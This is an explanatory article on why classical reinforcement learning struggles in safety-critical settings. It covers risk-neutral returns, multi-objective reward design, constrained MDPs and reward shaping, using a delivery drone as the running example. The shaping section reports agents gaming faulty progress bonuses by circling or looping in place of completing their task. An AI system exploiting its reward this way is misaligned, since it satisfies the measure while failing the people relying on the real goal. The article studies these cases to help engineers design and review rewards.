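# Limitations of classical reinforcement learning in safety-critical settings: generalisation, reward design and interpretability

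## Reinforcement learning and what safety-critical use asks of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Nobody shows it the right action, whereas in supervised learning a program learns from labelled examples. Agents trained this way have beaten strong human players at Go and many Atari games, and engineers have applied the method to robots, energy storage and self-driving cars.

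A delivery drone illustrates what changes when mistakes can hurt someone. In the hazard study *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated quadrotor the mission of taking off from a pad, crossing open air, flying through a forest and delivering a package. The drone carries a laser range sensor, a GPS receiver and a unit that senses its own motion. It must fly no faster than 15 m/s, stay at least 0.25 m from every obstacle and deliver within 0.5 m of its target.

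### The training loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, which for the drone would include its position, its velocity and the distances that the laser measures. The agent then chooses an action, such as a change in rotor thrust, using a policy, which is a rule that maps observations to actions. The environment moves to a new state, and a reward function, a formula that people write, assigns a number to the result. An episode ends when the drone delivers, crashes or runs out of time. In current practice the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes its weights a little after each batch of experience. The simulated drone trained for 20 million steps.

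The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real sensor readings often break this assumption. For example, a drone cannot detect a gust behind a row of trees, so two situations that look identical to the policy can turn out very differently.

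Training maximises the expected return. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The choice of γ affects safety. With γ = 0.99, the value that Senczyszyn and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and a crash penalty of 1,000 points 500 steps away counts for less than 7 points. This does little harm if the drone can still swerve at step 490, when the penalty is only slightly discounted, but it can do a lot of harm if the decisive mistake comes early, such as a detour that leaves too little battery for the landing.

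Most algorithms also estimate a value function. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a. Under the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An algorithm can therefore learn from each step without waiting for the episode to end.

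### How the policy learns

Q-learning estimates action values. After each step it moves its estimate Q(s,a) part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the new state. If the old estimate is 50, the reward 1, the best next value 60 and γ 0.99, the target is 60.4, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 51.04. The policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, except that during training it sometimes acts at random so that it can discover better actions. A table can hold the estimates when there are few states, but a drone has far too many, so a neural network has to approximate them, and the convergence guarantees for the table do not apply to the network. It is also harder to find the best action for four continuously variable rotors than to choose among four buttons. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal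 Policy Optimization Algorithms*, remarked that deep Q-learning did well on Atari games but that nobody had yet shown it to work well on continuous control benchmarks.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network gives a probability for each action, the agent tries the policy out for a while, and the algorithm raises the probability of actions that went better than expected. The measure of "better than expected" is the advantage A, roughly the return that followed the action minus the value of the state in which the agent took it; a second network, the critic, estimates that value. The danger is an update that goes too far, because a batch of experience is informative only about policies close to the one that collected it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method that Schulman and colleagues proposed, restrains the update. Let ρ be the new probability of an action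 divided by the old one. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is often 0.2. If a good action had probability 0.10, pushing it past 0.12 on the same batch gains nothing. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without the clipping the average was −0.39, mostly because of one disastrous task. The drone's policy also came from PPO with ε = 0.2. The clipping stabilises learning, however, and places no limit at all on what the drone does in the air.

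Q-learning and PPO are model-free, meaning that they do not learn to predict how the environment will respond. Model-based reinforcement learning learns to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, then uses the predictions to plan ahead or to generate extra training data for the policy. This can greatly reduce the amount of real experience needed, but errors in the learned model can lead to a worse policy. Training in a simulator that engineers wrote does not make a method model-based in this sense. PPO in a flight simulator, for example, is still model-free because it only samples from the simulator and does not learn a model of its own.

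### What "classical" means

"Classical" has no fixed meaning in reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses it for the methods that came before deep learning. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for conventional methods in general, including deep networks, in contrast to methods that model cause and effect. For the drone, the useful sense is a policy trained from scratch on a hand-written reward.

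Developers of language models instead use reinforcement learning to tune a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lists the ingredients as a base model, a reward function and a set of prompts. The reward often comes from a different source too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and developers train a second model to predict those preferences. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) distinguishes the two approaches by whether they use predefined rewards or human preferences, but this distinction doesn't always hold. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a newer variant in which a rule checks the model's output against a reference answer, and developers can write such a rule by hand, just as an engineer can write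 a drone's reward function.

The firmer difference is where training starts. A pretrained language model already has a large range of behaviours, and tuning makes some of them more likely. The drone's network starts from random weights, so its final behaviour comes from the reward, the training environment and the algorithm. Someone judging the policy therefore has fewer places to look for the cause of a failure, but also can't rely on the policy having any background knowledge. It will treat a person and a branch alike unless the reward or the training environment leads it to treat them differently.

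### What makes a use safety-critical

A use is safety-critical when failure can injure people or destroy things of value. In such uses, rare failures determine whether a policy is good. Ten thousand on-time deliveries do not make up for one drone that hits a passer-by in the face. Senczyszyn and colleagues accordingly list death or injury first among the losses to prevent and a failed mission last.

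Trial and error is dangerous outside a simulator, because a policy learns to avoid crashes largely by crashing. Some roboticists do train policies on real machines, but according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) this is slow, takes many samples and comes without full safety guarantees. Most use simulators instead, though a policy trained in one may behave differently in the real world.

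Someone must also be able to justify the system before it flies. With conventional control software, engineers can examine perception, path planning and motor control as separate modules. A policy that maps sensor readings straight to actions has no separate modules to examine. da Costa Cunha and colleagues list this opacity, along with weak generalisation and the need for large amounts of data, among the reasons why reinforcement learning is so little used in production. Their survey promotes a causal alternative, which gives them a reason to list many faults, but the hazard study starts from much the same criticism.

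Researchers disagree about how strong the justification must be. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) argue in *VESPA* that no probabilistic guarantee is enough in safety-critical domains and that high-risk uses need a formal proof. Senczyszyn and colleagues concede that their method cannot provide one for arbitrary neural networks, and instead test systematically within a restricted range of conditions. Requiring a proof is attractive, but a proof still depends on evidence. As König and colleagues acknowledge, it applies to a policy within a mathematical model of its environment, so someone still has to show that the model matches the real environment.

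### Why average return is a poor guide

Suppose policy A scores 100 on every flight. Policy B takes corners slightly more tightly and scores 102, but crashes on one flight in 1,000 and scores −1,000 on that flight. B's average is 0.999 × 102 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 100.9, so an algorithm that maximises expected return would favour B.

A larger crash penalty could fix this, but the size needed depends on the crash rate. In this example, the penalty must exceed 1,898 points for A to have the higher average score. If B crashed once in 10,000 flights, the figure would be 19,898. To set the penalty, the designer would therefore need to know the crash rate of a policy that does not exist yet. Testing offers limited help, because at its original crash rate B has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trial flights without crashing, and its measured average would then be 102.

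Expected return is only one way to rank policies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls it risk-neutral and surveys alternatives that penalise variance or bound a measure of risk. The ranking of A and B depends on which criterion one picks:

| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 100 | 100.9 | B |
| Worst possible return | 100 | −1,000 | A |
| Average of the worst 10% of flights | 100 | 91.0 | A |
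| Return that at least 99% of flights reach | 100 | 102 | B |

Each of these criteria has drawbacks. The worst possible return ignores probability, so a drone that maximises it may never take off, because a freak gust could always bring it down. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes a less strict version, proposed by Heger in 1994, that disregards extremely rare outcomes, but the last row of the table shows how such a rule can disregard the crash that matters. The principle behind the Bellman equation also generally fails under risk-sensitive criteria, because the best way to continue can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. The usual fix is to add that running total to the state.

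Experiments also show a gap between average return and safety. König and colleagues tried to verify six decision-tree policies for CartPole, a textbook task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The reward in this task closely matches safety, since the policy earns it for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. All six policies scored close to the maximum of 500, but the verification program could not prove any of them safe for even 200 steps, and for one it got no further than 27. The program can raise false alarms, but the researchers found actual failures in two of the six policies. One of those two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have roughly one chance in 8,000 of hitting such a start. A failure rate that low may be acceptable for some machines, but the average return cannot distinguish this policy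 from a far worse one.

A mean can hide danger even when a designer measures danger separately from reward. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy with a safety budget of 25 cost points per episode. If ninety episodes have no cost and ten have a cost of 100 each, the mean is 10, which is within budget. They also tested five standard algorithms, all designed to keep the mean cost within the budget, on simulated navigation tasks. Costs in the worst tenth of episodes were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so they are poor evidence that a good average conceals a bad tail. One algorithm did stay within budget on average, with a mean cost of 19, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, but it had almost stopped doing the task.

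Whoever has to approve the drone therefore starts by examining the reward, including how it combines several objectives and what behaviour it reinforces in practice, and the choice of whether to learn a model of the environment. They then examine how the policy performs in unfamiliar surroundings, what goal it has actually learned, how it transfers from simulator to hardware, how its decisions can be explained, how often it is likely to fail, and what limits engineers can prove or enforce on its actions.

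## Writing one reward for several objectives

The delivery drone has to be fast, keep clear of obstacles, save its battery and put the parcel down accurately, and these aims conflict. The shortest line through the forest passes close to the trunks, while a wide detour takes more time and battery. PPO and Q-learning need a single reward value at each step, so whoever writes the reward has to decide how much of one aim to give up for another.

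### Weights as exchange rates

The usual answer is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each r measures one objective, such as metres of progress or the number of collisions, and each w is a weight that the designer picks. Multiplying all the weights by ten does not change which policy is best, so only their ratios matter. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between their objectives. If the drone earns 1 point per metre of progress and loses 1,000 points per collision, one collision cancels out 1,000 metres of progress, even if the designer never considered that trade-off. The rate also depends on the units, so if an engineer switches from metres to kilometres and leaves the weight at 1, a collision cancels out 1,000 kilometres.

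A car shows what such a rate can permit. Suppose it earns +1 per kilometre and −100 per crash, and staying parked earns 0. If it drives k kilometres between crashes on average, its average reward per kilometre is

1 − 100/k

which is positive whenever k is above 100. A car that crashes every 150 km earns a third of a point per kilometre, so driving it beats leaving it parked. Someone who drove it 15,000 km a year would crash 100 times. For parking to win whenever a car crashes more than once in a million kilometres, the penalty would have to be a million points.

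Real driving involves many more terms. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car. Many of these have no common unit. Breaking a traffic law, for example, can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison. Any outcome the designer leaves out has a weight of zero, so a reward for progress with no term for comfort permits violent braking. Overlapping terms give an outcome too much weight. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, the damage to the car counts twice.

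A weighted sum also assumes that each unit of an objective is worth the same as the last. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. A reward proportional to progress gives both cars the same average, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

### What published driving rewards would accept

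Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the undiscounted return for staying parked, crashing halfway to the destination, and arriving safely.

Under seven of the nine reward functions, a policy that is certain to crash halfway gets a higher total reward than one that never sets off.

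The remaining two needed a finer check. It looks for the probability p of a safe arrival at which driving and parking have the same average return:

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

With the +1 and −100 reward and a 10 km trip, arriving scores 10 and crashing halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95, so p is 95/105, or about 0.905. That is 9.5 safe trips for every crash. Including the 5 km driven before the crash, this is one crash per 100 km, as before.

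Knox and colleagues compared these break-even points with accident rates for American drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still break even. One of the nine came from a racing game, and the researchers say it should not be judged by road standards.

These papers appeared between 2017 and 2020 and describe research prototypes, so they are weak evidence about the rewards that driverless-car companies use now. The check is still useful because it takes a few lines of arithmetic and needs no trained policy. For the drone, the three outcomes would be staying on the pad, hitting something halfway and delivering.

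A small crash penalty can help a policy learn early in training. An untrained policy crashes constantly, and if the penalty is large, the algorithm may correctly learn that, at its current skill level, staying parked earns more reward than driving. It then collects no more driving experience and never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, which makes the small penalty a temporary form of reward shaping. The final policy is then optimised for the reward that the designer intended.

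Designers seem to choose weights by what trains well. Eight of the ten teams described their process, and all eight had written a linear reward and adjusted its weights or terms until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. The teams therefore fitted the trade-offs between objectives to a particular algorithm, training length and simulator, and did not derive them from how bad a crash is.

Knox and colleagues propose money as a common unit. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure that agencies use to weigh small changes in the risk of death against costs. Pricing everything in dollars makes the terms easy to add, but the result still needs checking. If each kilometre driven were worth a dollar after other costs, the average reward would be positive for any car that killed fewer than one person per 11.6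 million km. Society may well want a stricter standard for a machine.

### Trade-offs that no weights select

Even a designer who is happy with the exchange rates may not get the policy they want. Suppose three drone policies have these scores for speed and for clearance from obstacles:

| Policy | Speed | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Cautious | 0 | 10 |

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Here no policy dominates any other. The undominated policies make up the Pareto set, and their scores make up the Pareto front. A sensible designer would pick a policy from the Pareto set, because every policy outside it is dominated by another.

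If speed has a weight w between 0 and 1, and clearance has the weight 1 − w, the fast policy scores 10w, the cautious one 10(1 − w), and the balanced one 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. The larger of 10w and 10(1 − w) is never below 5, so no choice of w selects the balanced policy. If it had scored (6, 6), equal weights would have selected it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, note that the same can happen wherever the front is concave (bends inwards).

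If the operator tosses a coin before each flight to choose between the fast and the cautious policy, the average scores are (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. On any single flight, however, the drone either skims the trunks or barely moves.

Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define two criteria that separate these cases. The first averages each objective's score across episodes and then rates those averages. The second rates each episode and then averages the ratings. If the rating is the lower of the two scores, the coin toss gets 5 on the first criterion and 0 on the second, while the balanced policy gets 4 on both, provided it scores the same on every flight. The second criterion usually makes more sense for safety, because keeping a safe distance on one flight does not undo hitting someone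 on another.

### Whether one number is enough

The weakness of weighted sums is part of a larger dispute. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Vamplew and colleagues quote passages in which Silver and colleagues claim that a single numerical reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. Silver and colleagues treat methods built for several objectives as solutions to special cases, which they expect a general solution to cover.

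Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a special case of a list of rewards, so a method that handles lists can also handle a single reward, but not the reverse. Besides the problem with concave fronts, they point out that an agent trained on one number learns nothing about the parts that went into it, so it has no basis for adapting if the operator's priorities change. They also argue from biology that animals could not run on one signal, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. That argument may matter for a theory of intelligence, but it has little bearing on how to write a drone's reward.

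The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. At the end of each flight, the designer could give the drone a reward equal to the lower of its total speed score and its total clearance score. Under this single reward, the balanced policy scores 4 and the other two score 0. However, this reward depends on the whole flight, while the reward in an MDP depends only on the current step. Adding the running totals to the state fixes this, as it did for the risk-sensitive criteria, but the agent must then learn a policy over a larger state space.

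In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. This holds for each of the three ways of stating a task that they considered: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

A small case illustrates the proof. Suppose a regulator wants the drone to pass every tree on the same side, so that people below can predict its path, but does not mind which side. With two trees, left-left and right-right are both acceptable. If both earn the highest possible return, then left and right must each be an optimal choice at each tree, so left-right, which breaks the rule, is optimal as well. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general version, the task "always go in the same direction", and adds that no Markovian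 reward can make a randomised policy the only optimal one. The remedy for the trees is again to enlarge the state, so that it records which side the drone took first and a reward can penalise switching.

Suppose the drone may take at most one of two risky shortcuts. If the reward must make taking neither, only the first and only the second equally good, the same argument makes taking both equally good too. Abel and colleagues show that, in a case of this form, a reward can rule out the forbidden policy if the acceptable ones may differ in value, as long as each is worth more than the forbidden one. A small penalty on every shortcut achieves this, though it also makes taking no shortcuts the best policy.

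*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains a counterexample from Abel and colleagues that is more worrying for safety, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither visits. For example, two drone policies might fly identically from the pad but react differently if a gust carried them over a road. If no gust does so in training, their returns are equal, and no reward function can rank one above the other.

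Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists. The algorithms need a finite environment, so they cannot check the drone's reward directly. Silver and colleagues are right that a richer state lets one number express much more than a weighted sum can. But engineers mostly write weighted sums, and Vamplew and colleagues have the better case against those.

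### Choosing the trade-off after training

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards separate. Each step returns a vector, such as one number for speed and one for clearance, and training produces a set of policies with different trade-offs. Someone then picks from the set, which is easier than guessing the right weight in advance. For example, they might choose between a four-minute delivery that passes half a metre from the trees and a six-minute one that stays two metres away. Knox and colleagues think this suits driving, where fuel prices change, but point out that somebody still has to settle on a trade-off before the car moves, so their checks still apply. Many of the algorithms generate their policies by training on different weighted sums, so they can miss the balanced policy just as a single weighted sum does.

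Teoh and colleagues tested how well such sets of policies perform in varied environments. They trained eight multi-objective algorithms across six simulated domains, though not every algorithm suited every domain, and changed the environment after each training episode. Their score compares an agent's trade-offs with the best known ones for the same environment. For two objectives, they rescale both to run from 0 to 1, find the area covered by all pairs of values that at least one of the agent's policies matches or beats, and divide it by the corresponding area for the best known policies, so a score of 1 is optimal.

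| Domain | Best algorithm's score |
|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.66 |
| Hopping robot | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | 0.41 |
| Grid with lava | 0.37 |
| Running "cheetah" robot | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.07 |

In one lava layout, an agent trained on that layout alone took the best route every time, while the agent trained on many layouts wandered and collected penalties. On a Mario stage held back from training, all the algorithms scored close to zero. The measure treats all objectives alike, so a reader cannot tell from a score of 0.56 whether the hopping robot was slow or kept falling over. Still, an operator who chose a trade-off from results in one environment could not count on getting it in another.

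The same experiments give one reason to keep objectives separate even when the operator has a fixed reward in mind. The standard reward for the hopping robot combines forward speed, control effort and a bonus for not falling. In six test environments, several multi-objective algorithms earned far more of this combined reward than soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm trained only on that reward. The best policy leaned forward for speed on a normal floor and gave more weight to staying upright on a slippery one, whereas SAC had learned one gait for every floor. The comparison slightly favours the multi-objective algorithms, because the researchers picked the best policy for each environment after measuring the results. They gave SAC the same number of runs and took its best result too, but a robot in use would need to know that the floor was slippery before it chose a gait.

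A single network can also cover many trade-offs if it receives the reward weights as an extra input. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) collect experience using only the standard weights but store each reward component separately, so they can rescore every recorded step under other weights. By default, half of the training updates use the standard weights. In the main version of the method, the other half use those weights multiplied by random factors between 0.25 and 4.

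This improved performance on the standard reward by about 10% across 23 simulated control tasks, even though half the updates were for other rewards. The researchers then changed the request after training on three tasks, asking for a different running speed, standing height or movement penalty. The average score on these altered objectives was 0.58, against 0.26 for a policy trained only on the standard reward. Scores fell as the request moved further from the standard one.

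An operator could increase the weight on clearance when the drone flies near a school, without retraining the policy. But the policy would have learned how to fly under the new setting only from flights made under the standard weights. Each setting is in effect a different policy, so evidence that one is safe does not show that the others are.

### Priorities and limits

Many people would say that safety shouldn't be traded for other objectives at all. A strict priority, or lexicographic order, follows this principle by comparing policies on collision risk first and using speed only to break ties. Vamplew and colleagues cite this as a preference that no single number can represent. Whatever penalty W the designer puts on a collision, a gain of g points for speed will outweigh any increase in collision probability smaller than g/W. A large enough W would still put a short list of policies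 in the right order, but no W is large enough for a continuous range of policies.

However, strict priority, like the worst-case criterion, favours a drone that never takes off, so speed is never used to break a tie. The natural fix is to choose the best-performing policy among those whose risk is below a set limit.

A constrained MDP does this. It adds a cost signal to the reward, for example 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and asks for the policy π that solves

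maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected return, J_c the expected total cost of an episode and d the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. A common way to solve the problem is through the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_r − λ(J_c − d)

in which the multiplier λ is a price on cost. Training alternates between two steps. It adjusts the policy to increase L, and then it updates the multiplier:

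λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

with η as the step size. Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per flight, the current policy averages 0.03, λ is 500 and η is 10,000. The price of a collision rises by 10,000 × 0.02 = 200, to 700 points. If the collision rate then drops to 0.005, the price falls by 50, to 650.

For any fixed λ, the policy still maximises a weighted sum, J_r − λJ_c. However, the designer now chooses a tolerable collision rate, and training searches for the λ that produces it. This removes the difficulty with policies A and B, where the right crash penalty depended on the crash rate of a policy that did not exist yet.

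The limit applies to an average, though. A limit of 0.01 collisions per flight permits one collision in every 100 flights, so a company making 1,000 deliveries a day could have ten collisions a day and stay within it. Discounting can make the limit much weaker. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts for less than 1% of its full value, so a policy that crashed at that step on every flight would satisfy a limit of 0.01 on discounted cost. For a safety limit, it is therefore better to count collisions without discounting.

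Setting a limit on average clearance does not make the balanced policy the best choice either. If the designer requires an average clearance of at least 4, the operator can meet it by flying the fast policy 60% of the time and the cautious one 40% of the time, with an average speed of 6, against 4 for the balanced policy. In the Lagrangian, the fast policy scores highest when the multiplier is below 1 and the cautious one when it is above 1; the balanced policy never scores highest. To rule out bad individual flights, engineers need a limit on the worst episodes or a shield that blocks unsafe actions as the drone flies.

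### How well constrained methods keep their limits

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods that take cost into account, plus ordinary PPO, on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one task a robot steers around hazards, and in another a humanoid walks under a low ceiling. Each policy trained for 500 million steps, and the researchers generally repeated the training ten times. A policy counted as safe if its average undiscounted cost per episode was below 25.

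| Method | How it handles cost | Within the limit (of 24) | Highest reward while within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining safety budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| PPO-Cost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed weight | 12 | 1 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |
| P3O | Increases a penalty while cost is too high | 17 | 8 |
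| PPO-PID | Uses a multiplier with a more responsive update | 19 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | Bounds cost while restricting each policy update | 20 | 6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Uses a learned multiplier | 23 | 2 |

PPO-Cost, the weighted sum from the start of this section, used a weight of 1 on every task, and its results show that a single weight does not suit them all. On the hardest block-pushing task, its cost was 418, about 17 times the limit. On the easiest task of running under a speed limit, its cost was only 1, and PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward by incurring more of the cost the limit allowed.

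The better constrained methods kept average cost within or close to the budget. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it once, with an average cost of 25.3, and PPO-PID exceeded it five times, never by more than 1.5 points. These results are more encouraging than those of Tetteh and Fleming, who found that most policies exceeded their budget even on average. But Tomilin and colleagues measured only average cost, so their results do not show whether the worst episodes were any better than the ones Tetteh and Fleming found. They also averaged the figures over repeated training runs, whereas an operator would install the policy from one run.

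Staying within the limit often greatly reduced reward. On the hardest version of the hazard-steering task, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 7, while P3O earned 56 and also kept to the limit. On the hardest task for a six-legged robot, which had to walk without putting four of its feet down, five methods met the limit but barely attempted the task and earned almost nothing. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35. It adapted to both, but tightening the limit by 10 points reduced reward far more than loosening it by 10 points increased it.

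Most of these results come from policies that received exact readings of their own motion and, where needed, of nearby hazards. When the policies received camera images instead, no method, including unconstrained PPO, learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the constrained methods lost reward and did not reliably stay within the limit.

Methods can also exceed the limit during training and still end below it. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four of the constrained methods on the easiest speed-limit task. All four ended below the limit, but three exceeded it during training. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the entire allowance of 25. Such overshoots are harmless in a simulator, but a drone learning outdoors in the same way would have real collisions while the multiplier was still rising.

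## Checking what the reward really pays for

The simplest reward for the delivery drone is 1 point for a parcel on the target and 0 for everything else. This reward is hard to get wrong but also hard to learn from. A network that starts from random weights will almost never fly through a forest and put a parcel down within half a metre of a mark, so nearly every episode returns 0 and PPO has no good actions to reinforce. Engineers call such a reward sparse. The usual solution is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way, such as a point for each metre the drone moves closer to the target. The policy then gets useful feedback from its first flights, but because these points reward something other than delivery, it may find a way to collect them without delivering anything.

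### A progress bonus that rewards circling

Suppose the drone is 100 m from its target and earns 50 points for a delivery. It also earns 1 point for every metre it moves closer to the target, and loses nothing when it retreats. A direct flight that ends in a delivery earns 150 points.

Now suppose the drone flies in a circle 20 m across. On each lap it gets 20 m closer to the target and then 20 m further away, so it earns 20 points for about 63 m of flying. If its battery lasts for 1,000 m, it can complete 15 laps and earn 300 points, twice what it would earn for a delivery. Without discounting, a larger delivery bonus would not fix this, because the drone could circle first and deliver just before the battery ran out.

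Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent earned a bonus for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing for moving further from it, so it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Course slides from Brown University (2024) give another example, a soccer robot whose bonuses for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

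In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) deliberately made the same mistake. Their agent, which could see only a few cells around it, had to cross a small grid by finding the only gap in a wall or, in a second task, in a strip of lava that ended the episode. The bonus rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise retreat. In 20 training runs of 3 million steps each, no agent learned either task, and the trained policies went in loops in almost every test episode. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns. Repeated forever, this earns about 2.0 points after discounting, while the reward for reaching the goal is less than 1.

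### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The obvious repair is to charge the drone for retreating. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how to do it. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, and adds this bonus to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

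A natural potential for the drone is minus its distance to the target in metres, so getting closer raises the potential and retreating lowers it. The factor γ ensures that the intermediate potentials still cancel when the algorithm discounts later rewards.

The table compares two flights that start 3 m from the target, with γ set to 0.9 to make the discounting visible. One flies straight to the target, and the other retreats once on the way.

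| Step | Direct flight | Discounted bonus | Flight with a retreat | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 m to 2 m | 1.200 | 3 m to 2 m | 1.200 |
| 2 | 2 m to 1 m | 0.990 | 2 m to 3 m | −0.630 |
| 3 | 1 m to target | 0.810 | 3 m to 2 m | 0.972 |
| 4 | | | 2 m to 1 m | 0.802 |
| 5 | | | 1 m to target | 0.656 |
| Total | | 3.000 | | 3.000 |

The totals agree because the sum telescopes. Written out, the discounted bonuses of an episode are

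(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the drone started and not on what it did. The bonus therefore adds the same constant to every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best.

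*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it is too strong to say, as people sometimes do when summarising this, that a loop earns no shaping reward. In the table, the step forward and the step back together earn 0.57. The drone loses this gain later because the detour delays all its remaining bonuses and discounting shrinks them.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any change to the reward that doesn't come from a potential function, other than multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows something more about the environment. A reviewer can therefore ask the drone's engineers which potential function their progress bonus comes from. If they can't name one, the reviewer should work out how much reward a loop gives, as above.

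### What the theorem does not repair

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that potential-based shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves the full ranking of policies and not just the best one. It therefore also preserves any mistakes in that ranking. Knox and colleagues found seven driving rewards that rank a guaranteed crash above staying parked, and adding a potential-based bonus to them would not change that.

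The theorem also leaves open how fast a policy learns, or whether it learns at all. The ideal potential is the optimal value function itself. Klassen notes that it would make every optimal value in the shaped task zero, which would make learning easy, but a designer who already knew that function would hardly need to train a policy. In practice designers use a rough substitute such as distance, and the choice of distance matters a lot. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared the straight-line distance to the goal with the length of the shortest path around obstacles. These are their results for the lava task with the larger of two fields of view, with ten training runs for each bonus:

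| Bonus | Final success rate | Runs that never learned | Early training episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest path | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| Progress bonus with no charge for retreat | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

The shortest-path potential helped because it led the agent to the gap. The straight-line potential did not account for the lava and gave no clear benefit. The agents with the faulty progress bonus were the only group that never completed the task, but they also died least often, so an engineer who counted only deaths would have preferred them.

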